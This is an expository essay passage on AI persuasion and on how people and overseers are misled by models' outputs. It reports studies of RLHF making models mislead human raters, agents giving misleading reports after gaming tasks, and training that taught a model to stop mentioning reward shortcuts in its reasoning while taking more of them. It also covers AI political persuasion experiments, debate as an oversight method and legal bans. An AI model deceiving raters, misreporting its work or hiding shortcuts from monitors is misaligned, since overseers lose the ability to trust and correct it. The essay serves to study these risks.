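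Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers to questions about a text, or the computer programs it wrote, were correct. RLHF didn't make the model better at either task, but it raised the rate at which people accepted wrong outputs as correct by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs.

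The judges saw wrong answers, so this was a test of false claims. But it also shows how training can make a sensible rule for interpreting evidence less reliable. Before training, convincing answers may well be more likely to be right. Training then favours whatever convinces people, including in wrong answers, so convincingness becomes a weaker sign of correctness. A rater who doesn't know this keeps trusting convincing answers as much as before. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's receiver makes a similar mistake when he ignores that the persuader chose a story because it would fit the evidence.

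Later work has found AI agents misreporting longer pieces of work. The post *Why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek v4 Pro, finds that a misleading report often follows written reasoning with no plan to deceive. Typically, the model writes only that it will now summarise what it has done. Across many models, those that cheat more on tasks also more often make up plausible answers to impossible questions, such as questions about a software tool that doesn't exist. The post treats this as only weak evidence of a general tendency to say whatever sounds right, because some developers may put less effort into preventing both problems.

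### Training that teaches a model to keep quiet

Supervisors often check an AI system by reading the reasoning it writes while it works. This reasoning can become less informative if training also acts on it. Google's safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run of this kind, in which a model learned to mention its shortcuts less often. A shortcut here means getting a high score without properly doing the task. References to shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

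The model was still taking shortcuts. Features of the solutions that usually indicate shortcuts became 26% more common during the run. In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, references to shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that training on the reasoning caused the drop in those references. This was a small training run, and Google didn't use it for any released model.

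Suppose a supervisor knows from experience that the model takes a shortcut in 20% of tasks and mentions 89% of its shortcuts, so she sees one mentioned in about 18% of tasks. Then the model starts taking shortcuts in 25% of tasks but mentions only 64% of them, so she sees one mentioned in 16% of tasks. If she still thinks the model mentions 89% of its shortcuts, she will conclude that it now takes them in only 18% of tasks.

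She will also put too much trust in reasoning that shows no shortcut. When she sees none, she thinks there is about a 3% chance that the model took one, but the real chance is now about 11%. She is in the same position as the trader who learned what red and green signals meant before the forecaster swapped them.

The model in this example never has to make a false statement. The supervisor has accurate data but interprets it with a likelihood that is no longer correct, so the example is closer to the theory of misspecified models than most of the experiments with human readers are. But Google measured only what its model wrote, not how far a real supervisor would be misled. A supervisor who also inspected the solutions could notice that shortcuts were becoming more common.

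### Political conversations and the number of claims

The largest experiments have tested AI as an advocate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants then rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims.

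AI models persuaded people most when they made many factual claims. Models told to focus on facts and evidence shifted people's views by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Telling stories and appealing to people's moral values were less persuasive than providing information.

The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions were also less accurate than average:

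| | Average conversation | Most persuasive combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Factual claims | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Accurate claims, roughly | 5 | 16 |
| Inaccurate claims, roughly | 1 | 7 |

The last two rows follow from the two above them. People in the most persuasive conversations heard about three times as many accurate claims as usual and about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

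However, the inaccuracies don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but didn't become more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more inaccuracies weren't more persuasive either. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not "more compelling than truth". The inaccuracies may arise because a model pushed to produce many claims runs out of accurate ones.

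*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) studied elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Its AI systems moved people towards candidates they had initially liked less, again mainly with facts and evidence. In all three countries, models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-wing ones, although both were told to be truthful. They sometimes credited economic results to the wrong government, as PsyPost reported in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. A voter who believes such a claim may draw the wrong conclusion about which policies work, even if the economic figures are right.

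Both studies checked claims one at a time, so a conversation could score 100% for accuracy and still leave out everything on the other side. Rand made this point himself in remarks published by AIhub. The studies therefore measured how often the AI made false claims, but not how often it gave a misleading reading of true ones.

The psychologist Tom Stafford thinks the results are good news. In *Language models are persuasive*, he argues that people respond to evidence and argument rather than psychological tricks, and that they will stop trusting models that turn out to be unreliable. His first point is a fair reading of what made the conversations persuasive. But people can only learn to distrust an unreliable model if they find out it was wrong, and later experiments suggest they rarely notice during a conversation.

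### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than every group of humans they tested across 18,978 text conversations. The humans included ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. AI outperformed the debaters even though they chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000.

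The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a further eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They also limited one version of the AI to replies about as long and as slow as a debater's:

| Persuader | Average reply | Average wait | Shift in opinion, compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 words | 95 seconds | 6.0 points less |
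| Debaters after coaching | 59 words | 110 seconds | 4.1 points less |
| Restricted AI | 55 words | 92 seconds | 4.2 points less |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 words | Under 1 second | – |

When AI was restricted to human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than a coached debater. The restriction cut the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. The correlation is strong, but 13 averages can't prove that the number of claims was the cause. The restriction also made replies shorter and slower, and long, fast replies may have left people less time to think of objections.

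Participants hardly noticed inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot.

The receiver in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model would have been better protected, because he checks a story against data he already has. These participants got most of their data from the persuader. They mistakenly treated unchecked claims from a committed advocate as evidence, and perhaps took a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case. A patient makes a similar mistake when he relies on a healer's success stories without asking how many other patients the healer treated.

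Five to ten months later, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants about the same issues again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

In a separate experiment, AI also raised more money than professional canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. People who had talked to an AI gave the charity 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had talked to the canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about whether to donate.

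### Dialogue that corrects false beliefs

The same methods can make people's beliefs more accurate. Earlier experiments cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems could persuade people to give up conspiracy beliefs as well as adopt them. A model that argues for a true position also has more supporting facts to choose from, so it doesn't need to invent any.

People's opinion of the source still matters. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics in three rounds of conversation. Its instructions were to argue for the consensus among academic economists without deceiving anyone or making up evidence. The corrections worked less well when people had reason to think the AI was politically biased.

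Knowing that a message came from an AI made little difference to how much it persuaded people. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages about policy shifted people's views by 9.7 points on average. Messages labelled as AI-written moved people about one point less than the same messages labelled as human-written, a difference that could easily be chance. Almost everyone believed the labels. People seem to discount a persuader more for having an agenda than for being an AI, as Schoar and Sun's viewers discounted advisers who earned commission.

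That discount protects people from biased advocates but also makes them less willing to accept accurate corrections. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's sceptical receiver faces the same trade-off.

### What cheaper search changes

Persuasion has usually taken skilled labour, and *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) offers a mathematical explanation. In the paper's model, a persuader has a list of true facts and looks for a selection that raises the receiver's belief in some claim above a given level. The receiver updates correctly on the facts he hears but doesn't ask what the persuader left out. Wojtowicz argues that choosing a model to frame public information is an equivalent problem, so the explanation would also apply to persuaders like Schwartzstein and Sunderam's.

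Choosing which facts to tell Pat is hard because each fact can change what the others mean. If Pat hears only that the fund's manager has left, he may worry. If he also hears that she was responsible for the fund's worst years, her departure is good news. The broker can't judge each fact separately, and 40 facts allow about 1.1 trillion possible selections. But once the broker has found a good selection, Pat can work out what it implies with a single calculation.

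Wojtowicz proves that this problem is *NP-complete*. Solutions to such problems are quick to check, but no method can find them quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. This result could help explain why people accept stories from others that they would never have come up with on their own.

The theorem is correct, but its published proof has a gap. The proof translates a puzzle known to be hard into a persuasion problem. The puzzle is to choose sets from a list so that each item belongs to exactly one chosen set, but the translation requires only that each item belong to at least one chosen set and that no item belong to all of them. The sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} meet these requirements, although each item belongs to two of them. Also, in the persuasion problems that the proof constructs, the persuader can do as well as possible just by reporting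 every fact.

A different translation repairs the proof. Suppose every fact rules out some unfavourable possibilities but also one favourable possibility, so reporting too many facts hurts the persuader. Finding a good selection can then be as hard as covering every item on a list with a limited number of sets, another NP-complete problem.

The theorem describes the worst case, and many real cases are much easier. Wojtowicz notes that someone who wants an average to look high can report only the highest numbers. In the startup example, the persuader had only four places to put a break. The theorem also applies to AI systems, but a persuader rarely needs the best possible message, and AI lets them try many with little effort until they find one that is good enough.

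In the 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested this kind of search. They trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. The first model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the second picked the most promising. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive, but more heavily trained commercial models only 0.6 points more. It also made the open-source models slightly less accurate. The commercial models may have gained less because their replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

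Search that takes little compute can also help a rival who wants to undo the broker's selection. She may need only one fact that he left out, and she can test the omitted facts one by one. With 40 facts, that takes at most 40 calculations. But she has to know which facts the broker had available and get Pat to listen. If no single fact is enough, she needs a search like the broker's.

The theorem assumes that the facts are true, so it doesn't cover the problem of checking them. The participants who couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones would have needed to look up dozens of claims after each conversation.

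### Campaigns outside the laboratory

Influence campaigns outside the laboratory can look different from these experiments. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on accounts it banned for using its models in covert campaigns. In August of that year, it described an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to write articles for fake news sites and comments for social media. Most of the social media posts OpenAI identified drew few or no likes, shares or comments.

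A fake news site deceives readers about who is speaking, which is different from giving them a misleading reading of true data.

Counts of likes and shares show how far the material spread, but not whether it changed anyone's beliefs. The laboratory studies measure beliefs carefully, but their participants had agreed to take part, and many were paid. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out.

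Some campaigns now reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. The hardest part may be getting people to talk for long enough. Conversations in the main part of their study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few voters are likely to spend that long debating policy with a stranger's chatbot. If a campaign held such conversations with one voter in a hundred and had the same effect on each as in the study, it would move average opinion by about 0.13 points at first and 0.02 points several months later. A chatbot that people already consult every day would have many more chances to influence them, and wouldn't need to persuade them to start a conversation.

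## What protects an audience or an agent?

The most reliable protection is to judge a story by data that arrived after it was told. But this takes time, and it fails if the persuader can keep changing the story. Quicker defences, such as distrusting anyone who stands to gain from persuading them, tend to make people reject true explanations along with false ones.

### Testing a story on new data

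In the startup example, the story of a fresh start fits the entrepreneur's record five times as well as the truth does. Suppose the investor writes down both forecasts, 80% and 57%, and scores them on her later startups, which really succeed 57% of the time. Each success is 1.4 times as probable under the false story, and each failure is 2.1 times as probable under the truth. On average, the number of startups the truth needs to catch up is

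ln 5 / [4/7 × ln((4/7)/0.8) + 3/7 × ln((3/7)/0.2)] = 1.61 / 0.134 ≈ 12.

Few entrepreneurs start seventeen companies. It likewise took about twenty more years of share prices before the story in *Good to Great* fitted worse than the less interesting alternative.

The investor also has to hold the persuader to the original forecast of an 80% success rate. Suppose eight of the next fourteen startups succeed, so that the true model does slightly better than the persuader's. If the last four all succeeded, the persuader can say that the entrepreneur has made another fresh start. This new story fits the whole record 2.9 times as well as a single success rate does, and it forecasts an 83% success rate.

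A persuader who kept the original break but revised the 80% as results came in would never lose the lead. The lead would settle at about 1.8 to one, because a fresh start explains the two early failures better than a constant rate of 57% does. But the forecast would fall towards 57%, so the investor would end up forecasting correctly while still believing a false history.

Insisting that each new story fit better than the persuader's last one doesn't help either. Schwartzstein and Sunderam consider an entrepreneur whose first startup has failed and an investor who is open to any model. The persuader first says that people who fail once always succeed the next time. If the second startup fails too, this story has a fit of zero, so any replacement beats it and the persuader can raise the forecast for the third startup to 100%. If the second succeeds, the forecast is 75%. The forecast averages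 92%, compared with 86% when the persuader speaks only once, after both results, and a correct average of 33%.

### When the truth wins in the long run

Most people don't keep score so deliberately. Cuimin Ba's *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) describes someone who uses one model at a time and switches only when the data are sufficiently more probable under a rival model. Esponda and Pouzo's learner, who became certain that a fair coin had a 60% chance of heads, would do better under this rule if somebody proposed 50%. After 100 flips with 50 heads, the sequence is about 8 times as probable under the fair coin as under the 60% coin. After 200 flips with 100 heads, it is about 60 times as probable.

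Jin (2026) states the general result in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*. If the data don't depend on what the learner does, a misspecified model never persists against a rival that includes the true process, but somebody has to supply that rival.

The guarantee also fails when people's choices affect what they see. Ba finds that a wrong model can then persist against the correct one even with unlimited data, and that a simple wrong model held with firm beliefs can be more durable than a complicated correct one. The marketer who overlooks the damage her cold calls do can keep her wrong model because it predicts the same sales as the true one for as long as she keeps calling. Learning algorithms can have a stronger safeguard, since no-swap-regret learning limits what an opponent can extract even when the data depend on the learner's own play.

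Some explanations fit equally well no matter how much data arrives. In one of Jin's examples, a worker with a stalled career can conclude either that she has no ability or that she has ability and her circumstances exactly cancel it out. The first explanation requires one coincidence and the second requires two, so Bayes' rule favours the first, by odds that grow with the square root of the amount of data, even though both predict her results equally well. More data would therefore help a persuader who wanted her to blame herself. This extreme result requires exact cancellation, and if her circumstances offset her ability only approximately, enough data would eventually distinguish the two explanations.

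### Demanding that the data rule out other causes

A stricter test is to refuse to believe a causal claim until the data rule out the alternatives. This test still fails against the business school in *Causal Persuasion*, which uses job experience to make an MBA seem to raise pay.

In the example, experience raises pay. Experience is unrelated to having an MBA across the whole workforce, but the two are related among people with the same pay. If high pay led people to take MBAs, experience would also lead to MBAs by raising pay, and the two would be related across the whole workforce. They aren't, so the receiver rules out reverse causation and concludes that the MBA raises pay.

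His mistake is to consider only causal graphs made up of the variables he has heard about. An unmentioned common cause, such as ability, would produce the same pattern. So a truly careful listener would also have to ask what the school left out, and could then seldom accept a causal claim from this kind of data.

Even the paper's less demanding standard blocks many true claims. A sender can easily prove a real effect if the outcome has another cause that is unrelated to the supposed cause, or if two independent variables affect the outcome only through the supposed cause. Without such variables, the sender may have to reveal a very large number of others, and sometimes no disclosure is enough.

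Proving that there is no effect is even harder. Immigration and crime are correlated in aggregate data, partly because immigrants tend to settle in poor urban areas, but the causal studies that *Causal Persuasion* cites find that immigration has no effect on overall crime. As with the MBA, until a sender has revealed every common cause, some correlation remains and the receiver keeps inferring a causal effect.

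A second false story can protect a receiver from the first while revealing fewer variables than the truth would. Suppose some people win MBA scholarships by lottery. An employer who doesn't want to pay for MBAs can point out that winning makes people more likely to take the degree but is unrelated to their pay. By the same reasoning as before, the receiver concludes that high pay leads people to take MBAs. This is also false, but it protects him from the business school, because no causal graph of the variables he then knows about fits both the lottery and the experience data. If the school speaks first, the employer can't use the lottery and has to reveal both ability and social skills. A regulator who disclosed those two variables at the start would block both false stories.

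Naive receivers, who accept any story consistent with the data, can lose a correct belief. Suppose a worker rightly thinks that high pay leads people to join unions, but is wrong about something else that affects pay. If a union disproves that mistake, then in the theory she discards her whole model, and she may accept the union's story that membership raises pay. People who correct one belief at a time would be safer. Ambuehl and Thysen's experiment tested only the naive receiver's standard, so it doesn't show how many people could meet a stricter one.

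### Doubting the source

Distrust is the simplest defence, but it can lead an audience to reject a true model. Suppose Pat is 20% confident that a fund is good, and wrongly believes that high returns are pure luck, with a 35% chance for good and bad funds alike. The broker correctly tells him that the chance is 75% for good funds and 25% for bad ones. Both models give a 35% probability of a high return, so after seeing one Pat would normally accept the broker's model. If he marks down self-serving stories by even 1%, he rejects it and stays at 20% confidence that the fund is good, when the correct figure is 43%.

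Greater distrust also changes what persuaders say. By Schwartzstein and Sunderam's formula, if Pat's discount is close to 65%, the broker can persuade him only of stories that keep his belief near his prior of 20%. If the discount is above 65%, Pat won't accept any story that suits the broker.

Reasoning about the sender's motives, as Bauch and Foerster's receiver does, has a similar drawback. In their main example, even the smallest conflict of interest prevents full honesty when the record is extreme, such as an unbroken run of successes.

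Doubt can protect an audience better in a long relationship, because the sender has a reputation to lose. Ko (2025), in *Persuasion in the Long Run*, studies a seller whose products are good 30% of the time. Buyers gain $1 from a good product and lose $1 on a bad one. The seller commits to a test that passes every good product and three in seven bad ones, so 60% of products pass. This test is like the investigation that Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor designs. Buyers initially trust the test but suspect that it may be noise, passing 60% of products regardless of quality.

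Each good purchase multiplies the odds of the seller's account over noise by 1.67, and each bad one divides them by 1.4. If buyers need less than a 1.4-fold advantage for noise before they switch to it, one bad product at the start is enough, and half of first purchases are bad. Buyers who switch never buy again, so they see nothing that could restore their trust. The seller therefore sells less than 30% of his products on average in the long run. With a fully accurate test, he would sell exactly 30% and never raise doubts, so a patient seller prefers to be honest.

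These buyers lose nothing by abandoning the misleading test, because half the products that pass it are bad. But if the test passed only one in seven bad products, following it would earn buyers an average of 20 cents per product offered. A quarter of first purchases would still be bad, and each would make noise 2.8 times as probable. Buyers who switched on that much evidence would permanently give up a useful test at least a quarter of the time.

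A doubtful audience also needs a way to check what it is told. In another of Ko's examples, a traffic authority puts up signs on every road with speed enforcement and on three in seven roads without it. Drivers who obey a sign never learn whether anyone was enforcing the limit. Those who speed where there is no sign find no enforcement, as the authority promised. Neither group sees evidence against the signs, so the authority can keep exaggerating indefinitely. The seller was vulnerable only because buyers discovered a product's quality after buying it.

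### Warning people in advance

Psychologists have tried to prepare people for manipulation before they encounter it, a method they call *inoculation*. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made short videos explaining techniques such as scapegoating and false dichotomies for *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022). When they showed some of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, viewers' ability to recognise the techniques improved by about 5% on average. The researchers tested viewers within about a day, and people who recognise a technique may still be persuaded by it.

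Training may also make people distrust true and false news alike. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed studies of games that teach players how fake news works, and found that players became more likely to call any headline false but no better at telling true from false. A later meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues (2025), which covered more kinds of inoculation, found that people did get better at telling true from false and did not become more distrustful in general.

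These trials mostly concern false or emotionally manipulative messages. A misleading interpretation of accurate data lacks those warning signs. Investors in Barron and Fries's study did little better after learning what their advisers stood to gain. In Musolff and colleagues' experiment, an anecdote affected people's estimates even when they knew beforehand that it was irrelevant.

### Letting AI systems argue

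Another proposal is to have two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Only the debaters could read the story being debated, but a tool confirmed which quotations were genuine. Human judges answered 88% of questions about the story correctly, compared with 60% when they had no help. Weaker AI judges answered 76% correctly, compared with 48% without help.

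*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found that AI judges did better with a debate than with a single AI arguing for an answer that might be wrong. But when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, a debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. Both studies used models that are now far behind the best.

In these experiments, a debater could refute a false answer by quoting the story. Disputes about interpretation may go differently. If the judge, like Pat, chose whichever reading best fitted the facts, a debater could return the judge to their prior belief by arguing that the facts were inevitable. An opponent could neutralise a true explanation this way as easily as a false one.

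### Banning manipulation

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, prohibits AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the system aims to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban took effect in February 2025 and the rules on penalties that August. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

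The European Commission's non-binding guidelines, published in February 2025, distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which the ban does not cover. This protects useful systems, such as chatbots that use accurate evidence to talk people out of conspiracy theories, but it also makes the ban hard to apply to model persuasion. If the broker's chatbot gave Pat the fund's complete record with a flattering interpretation, a regulator would have to show that the interpretation was deceptive, that it impaired his judgement and changed his decision, and that significant harm was likely, when Pat might only have bought a mediocre fund.
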